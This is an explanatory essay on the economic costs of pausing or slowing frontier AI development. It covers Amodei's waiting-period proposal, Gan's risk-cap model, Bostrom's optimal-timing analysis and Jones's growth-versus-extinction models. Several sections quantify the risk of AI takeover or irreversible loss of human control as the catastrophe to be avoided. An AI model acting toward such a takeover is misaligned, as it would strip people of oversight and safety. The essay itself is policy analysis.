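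Dario Amodei opposes a pause and instead proposes a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company could sell it but could not use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, does not propose slowing frontier AI yet. It wants the government to set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move computing power and staff into serving customers, building new applications, safety research, or defences against AI misuse. For now the cost is mostly preparation, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.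 Nobody can estimate the later cost until the government sets the thresholds.

### One late model or a slower research cycle

Suppose a rule holds back the release of one new model for 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. Collis and Brynjolfsson put the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $97 billion for 2024. If the new model adds 20 per cent to that, it is worth an extra $19.4 billion a year, and the delay costs

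$19.4 billion × 75/365 ≈ $4 billion.

The developer can use the finished model in its own research during those 75 days, so the next model is ready on time and the loss is limited to this one delay.

Amodei's wait instead lets customers have the new model immediately but stops the developer from using it to build the next one, which therefore arrives late. That model has its own wait, so the delays add up. The table shows how many days late each model reaches customers if every wait lasts 75 days.

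| Model | Wait before release | Wait before research use, if research stops | Wait before research use, if research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 75 | 75 | 15 |
| Third | 75 | 150 | 30 |
| Sixth | 75 | 375 | 75 |

The last column is closest to the proposal, because researchers would keep using the previous model. In this example, they do 60 days' worth of work in 75 days and lose 15 days per generation. If each model adds $19.4 billion a year, the research waits cost about $12 billion over six models, compared with $24 billion for the release waits. But the cost of the research waits grows with each generation, so the totals are equal after eleven models, and the research waits cost more after that.

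In forecasts of Amodei's proposal, too, the delays accumulate but stay well below the sum of the waits. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, forecast that repeated 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months, and 14-day waits by 37 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, counts six more generations of models. Six full 14-day waits would total 84 days, but he still considers Anthropic's offer hopelessly inadequate.

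In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Holding up a single large training run for six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Lifland, Gould and Bostock all used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their similar results don't independently confirm one another.

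These forecasts measure the delay in months. To express it as a loss to customers, an analyst also has to estimate how useful the delayed models would have been.

### How Gan's model works

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that does this. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

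At full speed, a developer uses 50 per cent of its computing for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for customers. Its total computing doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing used for capability research doubles the speed of that research, and better models speed it up further.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. When the developer uses the usual 5 per cent of its computing for safety research, a month of research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Extra computing has diminishing returns, so if the developer uses all of its computing for safety research, 20 times the usual share, it learns only 2.7 times as fast.

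The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard in any month is

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e⁻ˢ

A pause temporarily removes the danger of advancing, but the current model can still cause a catastrophe. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. At full speed H is 1.39, which gives a 75 per cent chance. Three-quarters of that danger comes in the last three months, when the models are most capable.

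The formula for what customers receive is

value of services in a month = √(quality of the model × computing used for customers)

Quality rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, four times as much computing is worth only twice as much to customers. Gan adds up the monthly values over two or five years, at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and compares the total with the total at full speed:

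service loss = 1 − (total value under the rule ÷ total value at full speed)

The result is a percentage of the services customers would have received, not a sum of money, and it excludes the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.

### What customers would lose under a risk cap

Gan considers a regulator who promises that the hazard will never exceed about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. To keep the final model within the hazard limit, safety knowledge has to reduce its hazard 57-fold. That takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing devoted to safety research, and the regulator has at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule.

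Gan estimates the cost of policies that begin with a period of safety research alone. In the most cautious policy, this period lasts a year. By then the developer's computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its original capability research with 12.5 per cent of its computing power instead of 50. It puts the remaining 87.5 per cent into safety research. Customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose all of the service value of the first two years and 13 per cent of the value over five years.

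The five-year loss is so small because Gan assumes that AI services become much more valuable over time. Computing doubles ten times in five years and quality rises tenfold, so a month of services at the end is worth about 100 times as much as a month at the beginning, before discounting. The first 30 months make up only 13 per cent of the five-year total. If every month were worth the same, losing 30 of the 60 months would halve the total.

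A cheaper policy is possible if the regulator can be sure that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes. Under this policy, the developer needs only 7.5 months of pure safety research. It then gives 21 per cent of its computing to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers until the period ends. The policy costs 4.1 per cent of five-year service value, though customers still lose about half of the first two years' value.

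The table gives the risk that each policy leaves if safety research is exactly as productive as assumed.

| Policy | Loss over two years | Loss over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | None | 75% |
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing on safety | 100% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |
| One year of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |

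The policy in the last row exceeds the monthly cap. The most cautious policy stays within the cap even if safety research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, when the remaining risk is 8 per cent. Customers therefore lose the extra 9 percentage points of five-year value because we don't know how productive safety research is. Good evidence on this could save them about two-thirds of the cost.

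The cap alone allows much more risk than the table shows. If a company stayed at the limit for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 per cent. The risks in the table are low because, under these policies, the hazard is far below the cap most of the time.

### The same formula applied to the other options

Gan's formula can also give a rough cost for the AI Futures Project's other three options. The calculations below use the group's example numbers and assume that each rule starts at the beginning of the 18-month period and that the pause lasts a year. Once the period ends, the developer returns to its usual division of computing.

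| Option | Delay at the end | Loss over two years | Loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year pause, all computing to customers | 5 months | About 25% | About 2% |
| 70% to customers, 25% to safety, 5% to capabilities | 15 months | About 33% | About 5% |
| Nine-month lag on models used for research | 8 months | About 27% | About 2% |

The year-long pause delays the end by only five months because computing keeps growing, and the developer catches up when it resumes. Customers are better off during the pause because they get all of the computing instead of 45 per cent, which at first makes their services worth about 50 per cent more. They lose only after the pause, when the models are less advanced than they would have been. Customers are also better off for the first 11 months with the minimum shares.

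These gains are real only if companies can sell the extra capacity. They also depend on what share of computing customers would have had without the rule. Gan assumes 45 per cent, while an example in Larsen and Dean's proposal gives customers 19 per cent and capability research 64. A rule that gave customers 70 per cent would help them more at first if they started from 19 per cent than if they started from 45.

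The estimate of a 15-month delay under the minimum shares is probably too high, because it omits the benefit of published safety research to capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects this research to help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of computing would. Including it reduces the delay in Gan's model to about 10 months.

None of these options guarantees a particular level of risk. Gan tested versions that each caused a year of delay, under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. Minimum shares reduced the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The lag had to last 21 months to cause a year's delay, and its effect ranged from raising the risk by 12 points to lowering it by 36. Slowing down exposes the world to dangerous models for longer, which can raise the risk if safety research achieves too little to compensate.

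### Which numbers are judgments

The AI Futures Project supplied the most important inputs to Gan's model, and described them as examples:

- the period lasts 18 months at full speed;
- the chance of AI takeover at full speed is 75 per cent;
- a good risk-cap regime would reduce that to about 40 per cent;
- there are three frontier companies;
- China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped.

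Gan chose the other main inputs, including the growth of computing, its division among the three uses, and the tenfold rise in quality. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. Gan derived the figure of 8.3 per cent by treating the risk-cap regime as a 12-month pause and calculating how productive safety research would have to be for the risk to fall from 75 to 40 per cent. The finding that customers could gain a great deal of safety by giving up 4.1 per cent of their services therefore depends on the group's opinion that a delay of about a year would greatly reduce the risk.

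The 75 per cent full-speed risk is far above the 5 to 10 per cent that the median AI researcher gives in the surveys Gan cites. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change what customers lose in the model, because Gan scales the cap down with the risk, but it does mean the policy reduces the risk by fewer percentage points. At a full-speed risk of 5 per cent, customers would still lose 4.1 per cent of five-year services under the cheaper policy, and the risk would fall to about 0.3 per cent, a drop of less than 5 percentage points compared with 67 in the original case.

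If the period lasts 36 months at full speed, the most cautious policy reduces five-year services by 43 per cent instead of 13, because customers then get nothing for the first 48 months. The group's views on timing can change quickly. In August its members' median dates for the automation of software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030. By November all of the forecasters expected a later milestone, AI that can replace human AI researchers, to arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

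Gan's policies also depend on the assumption that safety research on today's models will protect much stronger ones. In Nick Bostrom's timing model, a later pause can be worth more because better models could help with the research. Gan tested a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of early knowledge goes out of date. In that case, the best time to begin a one-year pause was month 9 instead of the start, but waiting lowered the remaining risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

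### Who pays

The cost falls mainly on people who would have used better AI in the next two or three years. Under the cheaper policy, they lose for two years half the services they would have received, but the loss looks small when measured over five years because later customers receive so much. As with delays in drug approval, some people may die while waiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

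The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares two ways to find computing for safety research. Taking it from customers makes their current services worse but leaves new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new models, so customers go without the improvements for longer, but it also gives safety researchers more time before each advance. The better source depends on how much better services will be once the period ends. If the improvement is large, customers lose a lot from delay, so the computing should come from them. If it is small, some should come from capability research as well.

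Under Gan's main assumptions, taking the computing only from customers reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Within Gan's limit on lost services, also cutting capability research would lower these risks by at most one more percentage point.

AI companies and their investors would bear costs that the service formula leaves out. Under the most cautious policy, a developer has no customers for 30 months, yet its computing still doubles every six months. Without sales, investors or taxpayers would have to pay for those chips. Companies could more easily survive a pause that sent all computing to customers.

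How a delay affects a company's competitive position depends on whether its competitors face the same rule. If the law made every frontier developer wait 60 days, none would gain an advantage over another. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies only to Anthropic, so competitors would gain part of what it lost, as with OpenAI's pauses. IFP says any policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies.

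### The rival that Gan leaves out

Gan's model represents a rival country as a 12-month limit on delay. The rival never reacts, catches up or causes a catastrophe of its own, so the risks in the tables are too low if slowing down lets a less careful developer take the lead.

The AI Futures Project estimates that American AI is only four to eight months ahead of China's. It expects China to take about a year to catch up because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models and would slow down too if the American frontier did. If China caught up in only six months, Gan's cheaper policy would miss the deadline. Keeping the same risk cap with six months of initial safety research would leave customers about 21 per cent of computing, instead of 39 per cent, until the period ended. Safety research would also have to be at least 0.72 times as productive as assumed for any rule to work,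 up from 0.57 times.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US lead over China in months matters less than its lead in computing. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that the extra computing lets the American company do research about 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability, so it could give up some of its lead and later regain it. That advantage would shrink if China pooled its computing in one project or if export controls on chips failed.

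Parrack also questions whether AI development would run at full speed without a policy to slow it. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. If a slower pace would have prevented some of those interruptions, comparing it with 18 months of uninterrupted progress overstates its cost.

A one-year delay may also be much shorter than safety requires. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an agreement with China. Gan's costs of 4.1 and 13 per cent are for policies that delay AI by no more than a year, so they are little help in estimating the cost of a much longer slowdown.

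## How do estimates weigh delay against the risk of catastrophe?

Gan's figures show what customers would lose in a slowdown, but they don't include the value of avoiding a catastrophe. Other researchers have tried to weigh the two together. A disaster that kills everyone also prevents all the later benefits of AI, so a delay that makes the disaster less likely can protect the benefits it postpones.

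### Deaths per day as a cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die of the disease without an operation. Waiting for a better surgeon makes the operation safer, but the patient may not live that long.

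In this analogy, the disease is ordinary mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. If he is right, each day of delay could lead to up to 170,000 deaths that the superintelligence would have prevented. About 21 million people would die during the 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock forecast.

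Counting deaths during a delay in superintelligence extends the "invisible graveyard" argument from drug approval to everyone on Earth. Unlike for a delayed cancer drug, no trial has measured how superintelligence would affect death rates. A death during the delay can be attributed to it only if superintelligence would have produced a treatment in time to save that person.

### Why a 97 per cent risk can break even

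Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people would live another 40 years on average, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth minus the median age. If the launch succeeds, everyone's chance of dying falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, and people live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately.

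Let x be the chance of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. In general, the break-even risk is 1 minus the ratio of life expectancy without superintelligence to life expectancy with it. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

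The 97 per cent figure is the risk at which life expectancy is the same with or without launching superintelligence, and Bostrom does not recommend taking such a risk. Launching with a 96 per cent chance that everyone would die immediately would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Bostrom notes that few people would accept even a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. The table of break-even figures in his paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is confusingly headed "Acceptable AI-risk". When a reader objected in the paper's forum discussion, Bostrom replied that it could be "highly misleading" to call a 97 per cent risk acceptable.

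The figure also depends on valuing a year of life many centuries from now as much as one next year. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years under Bostrom's formulas and the 40 years about 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44 per cent.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

A launch may become safer with time, so Bostrom's next model calculates how long to wait. It assumes that each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying per year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance per year afterwards. It also assumes that safety research reduces the risk of a failed launch by a fixed proportion each year. If that proportion is 10 per cent, a 20 per cent risk falls to 18 per cent after one year and about 16 per cent after two.

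Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent. Another year of research prevents more expected deaths than the wait causes only while the risk is above that level.

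The table gives some of Bostrom's results for the best delay. The columns show the risk if the launch happened today.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
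| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where the table has 31. A forum reader who rebuilt the model spotted the misprint.)

The longest delays come when safety research is slow but still useful. If it achieves nothing, there is no reason to wait, and if it works very quickly, a short wait is enough.

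Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. In the next table, each column after the first keeps the earlier changes and adds another. The last column adds the assumption that an extra year matters less to someone who already expects to live a long time.

| Starting risk and yearly reduction | Years of life count equally | 3% discount rate | Life after launch is twice as good | Extra years matter less in a long life |
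|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | No delay | 29 years | No delay | 4.4 years |

The best delay varies most in the bottom row, where it ranges from nothing to 29 years depending on how people value the future, even with the same risk and rate of progress. Discounting favours delay here because most of the gain from a launch lies centuries away. If life after the launch were much better as well as longer, discounting could favour speed, since impatient people would want it sooner.

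The model's death rate before launch also exaggerates the harm of waiting. A 1 in 40 chance of dying each year would mean about 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion people, more than three times the actual number. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 per cent, instead of 18.6 per cent. The best threshold is somewhere in between, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

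People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Bostrom's formula implies that someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose. A later launch would be favoured if a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. He rejects that view, suggesting that old age seems to have little value mainly because it now brings illness and loneliness.

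### Hurry first, then pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can directly test a system capable of becoming superintelligent. In one version, the system is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, the rate jumps to 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for the following year, before slowing again. If the risk is 20 per cent at the start, the best pause before launch is about nine months.

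If society could also speed up development, the optimal plan in the model would be to skip the five years and pause for 1.3 years once the system existed. The launch would then come almost four years earlier than with neither hurry nor pause. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan depends on the jump in safety progress, whose size he assumed. If researchers could learn as much from today's weaker models, there would be less reason to hurry. The plan also requires someone to be able to stop at the right moment, and Bostrom acknowledges that competition may leave the leading company little time to pause.

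Safety tests can make the best launch date earlier or later. Bostrom adds tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. In the version with a five-year run-up, they lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another version, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because society no longer has to treat a system that keeps passing as if it might be very dangerous.

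Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. It could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. Computing hardware could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Each of these risks favours a shorter delay than the formulas give, but he does not estimate how likely they are.

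### People who do not exist yet

All these results count only people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counted everyone who might live in the future as well. He argued that even a very long delay in developing technology could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely.

The reason is that the future could be very long. Suppose humanity would last another 100 million years if it survived the arrival of superintelligence. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would add a million years of human history on average, so even a thousand-year delay would be small by comparison. People who died during the delay would still lose their chance of a longer life, but they would be a tiny share of everyone whose life was at stake.

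Waiting is still risky on this view, because something else might wipe out humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which society should launch AI once another year of safety research would reduce the risk from AI by no more than that year's risk from everything else. If the other risks total 0.1 per cent a year, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about 29 years. Bostrom's model for existing people gives eight months for the same risk from AI.

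### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Bostrom's results depend on longer lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered what happens if AI mainly makes people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent for each year that society uses it, with a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. (The journal version appeared in 2024.)

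He estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent yearly chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. When it is worth ten times as much, the loss equals the gain and society should stop using the AI. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the loss would be 12 per cent from the start, and society should not use the AI at all.

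How soon society should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In a 2025 talk, Jones explained that people don't need a fourth flat-screen television but do need more years to enjoy what they have. If each doubling of consumption adds as much to well-being as the last, society should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold at a total extinction risk of 33 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much as the last, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent.

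Jones also calculated the largest one-off risk worth taking for growth permanently above the ordinary 2 per cent a year. He added cases in which AI makes consumption unlimited or halves the death rate.

| Value of each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
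| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

The middle row shows why even unlimited wealth may not justify much risk. On Jones's scale, a year of life today is worth 6 and a year with unlimited consumption is worth 7, so wealth can add at most one-seventh of the final value. After discounting, ordinary growth would eventually provide half of that gain anyway. The largest risk worth taking is therefore half of one-seventh, or 7.1 per cent.

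Longer lives don't lose value in this way. Jones assumes a death rate of 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200. At his discount rate, the 100 years count as 50 and the 200 years as about 67, and that gain alone would justify a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. Jones and Bostrom therefore agree that the medical benefits matter most. An analyst who expects AI to bring wealth but no great improvement in health should accept far less risk than either of them would accept for longer lives.

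In Jones's model, a much lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the future, can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In the middle row, it reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI brings only unlimited consumption. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. This second result differs from the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste* because Jones compares using AI now with never using it. Refusing the risk therefore deprives all future people of longer lives, whereas a delay would let most of them have the same benefits more safely.

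Jones acknowledges that waiting for a lower risk may be better than either of his options. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses, and an August 2025 correction to the calculations showed that pausing is sometimes best.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

Society can also spend money on safety instead of delaying AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of them. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's yearly GDP per person of about $85,000.

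The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone after ten years, and at most half of that risk is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Counting one future generation as large as today's population raises optimal spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

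Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third, because the risk was too small or the spending achieved too little. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026). In the same Stanford article, Jones calls for spending far more than society does now.

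The value of a life also gives a break-even point for delay. At $10 million each, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so lowering everyone's chance of death by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion. The surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues imply that delaying every new AI model by a month would cost American consumers roughly $5 billion a year. A year of that policy would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by about 1.5 in a million. The true break-even reduction is higher, because the $5 billion covers only consumers.

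If the delay instead postpones an end to ageing by a month, the break-even point is much higher. At the current death rate, about 650 people in every million die each month, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by roughly 650 in a million. The reduction in risk needed to justify a month's delay therefore depends heavily on whether the delay holds back a better chatbot or a cure for ageing.

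### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Most of Bostrom's critics object to leaving out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström points out that Bostrom's own earlier work made future people's welfare central to the debate. In the forum discussion, Oliver Habryka called the person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that earlier generations who followed it would have gambled humanity's survival on remote chances of immortality.

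Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the view, but thinks it may be part of a more complete one and is worth studying separately. He added that governments spend far more on people alive now than on future generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

Even modest concern for future people can make the best delay much longer. A forum reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rose from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6 per cent, a third of its level in Bostrom's version, and these people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

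Bostrom's model also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases, but only the second guarantees survivors who can have children and rebuild. Jones makes the same assumption in his growth model, but concedes that many people see the two risks differently, which could justify accepting less risk.

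Other critics argue that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Jan Kulveit, for example, says people want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom accepts that concern for children favours delay, but says that concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. That reply doesn't cover people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died.

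Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can decide whether to have surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the decision for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first. Bostrom has answered a similar point by saying that an analyst can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it means a favourable result doesn't give anyone the right to launch.

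The medical gains are another weak point. Bostrom admits that he picked a life expectancy of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily", but says that the exact number matters little with discounting. He is right, since at a discount rate of 3 per cent, raising it to a billion years moves the break-even risk only from 44 to 45 per cent. It matters more whether everyone gets the treatment. If only half the population did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 720 years and the undiscounted break-even risk would be 94 per cent, but the other half would be risking their lives without any medical benefit. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as a world in which a few people use AI to dominate everyone else.

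People might also live much longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer delay worthwhile. In one of his examples with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate before launch has already fallen to 1 in 1,400. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is.

Häggström worries that policymakers will take the paper as permission to race ahead, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he also ends it with a slogan about moving quickly, and presents the surgery comparison as correct without adding that it leaves out future people.

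### Assumptions that favour speed or delay

| | Favours speed | Favours delay |
|---|---|---|
| Whose lives count | Only people alive now, especially the old and ill | Future people as well |
| Main benefit of AI | Much longer lives for everyone | Higher consumption, or longer lives for a few |
| Value of extra consumption | Falls slowly | Falls quickly |
| Risk if launched today | Low | High |
| Safety research before launch | Achieves almost nothing, or works very quickly | Makes slow but steady progress |
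| When researchers learn most | After the advanced system exists, followed by a pause | While working on weaker systems |
| Discount rate, if AI only lengthens life | Low | High |
| Discount rate, if AI also makes life much better | High | Low |
| Medicine without superintelligence | Improves little | Greatly extends life |
| Other threats to humanity | Large or growing | Small |
| Effect of a pause on developers | Work moves to less careful ones | All of them slow down |
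| Alternative to launching now | Never launching | Launching later, at lower risk |

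## Do estimates of the cost of delay mislead in a predictable direction?

If estimates of the cost of delay were usually double the true cost, readers could halve them. Supporters of safety rules tend to think the estimates are too high, opponents tend to think they are too low, and both can point to real sources of error.

### Why estimates may be too high

Most estimates assume that the technology would advance smoothly without the rule. But an accident can delay a technology for longer than a rule would. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The FDA found that the researchers had broken the trial's safety rules and halted the university's gene therapy trials. Some other institutions suspended theirs. The FDA didn't approve its first gene therapies until 2017.

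Nuclear power had a similar setback. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and US regulators tightened their rules. They licensed no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012.

The accidents were only part of the cause. Early gene therapies seldom worked well, and one gave several French children leukaemia. American utilities had been cancelling reactors since the mid-1970s because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction costs were rising.

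An analyst can include accidents in the counterfactual. Suppose a rule delays a technology by six months. Without the rule, there is a 20 per cent chance of an accident that would set the technology back five years, which is an expected delay of 12 months. If the rule halves that chance, it saves six months on average, which offsets the delay it causes. If it only lowers the chance to 18 per cent, it saves about five weeks. For AI, the setback from an accident may be much shorter than five years, since OpenAI's pauses after its accidents in 2026 lasted days or weeks.

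A rule that delays AI may not delay its benefits if something else is already holding them up. Suppose AI would have found a promising drug by June 2028, but hospitals have no room for another clinical trial until January 2029. A rule that delays the discovery by six months would not make patients wait any longer for the drug. But if the trial could begin as soon as the drug was found, the same rule would delay the drug by six months, even if the trial itself took six years.

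Producers also adapt to rules. American officials once expected a strict limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers took precautions and had to destroy three, according to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999). An AI developer facing a testing rule could likewise start its tests while it is still training the model.

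Finally, some sponsors want large numbers. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) compares two estimates of the annual cost of federal rules. The White House budget office put it at $34 billion to $39 billion, which most experts consider too low. Mark Crain's study for the Small Business Administration put it at $1 trillion. A later study for the same agency, by Crain and Crain, left out the benefits of regulation even when the figures were readily available. They said the agency's Office of Advocacy had not asked for benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of an Estimate of the Total Costs of Federal Regulations*. A sponsor can therefore influence a study through the question it asks.

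### Why estimates may be too low

Products that nobody attempts leave no sales or launch dates to study. Harrington and colleagues listed the costs of environmental rules and noted that agencies' forecasts omit discouraged investment and slower innovation, and only sometimes include waiting time. In *Three Myths about Federal Regulation*, McLaughlin and Mulligan argue that people wrongly think of regulatory costs as mainly paperwork, and so undervalue what companies could otherwise have done.

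Economists have estimated some of these hidden costs. In models of the whole American economy, environmental rules cost society 30 to 50 per cent more in the long run than companies spend on compliance. Estimates from company accounts vary much more. One study of the steel industry found that an extra dollar of reported spending on pollution control was associated with up to $12 of extra total cost. Another, covering 11 industries, found only 80 cents, which suggests that companies saved money elsewhere. The hidden costs may therefore be very large or negative.

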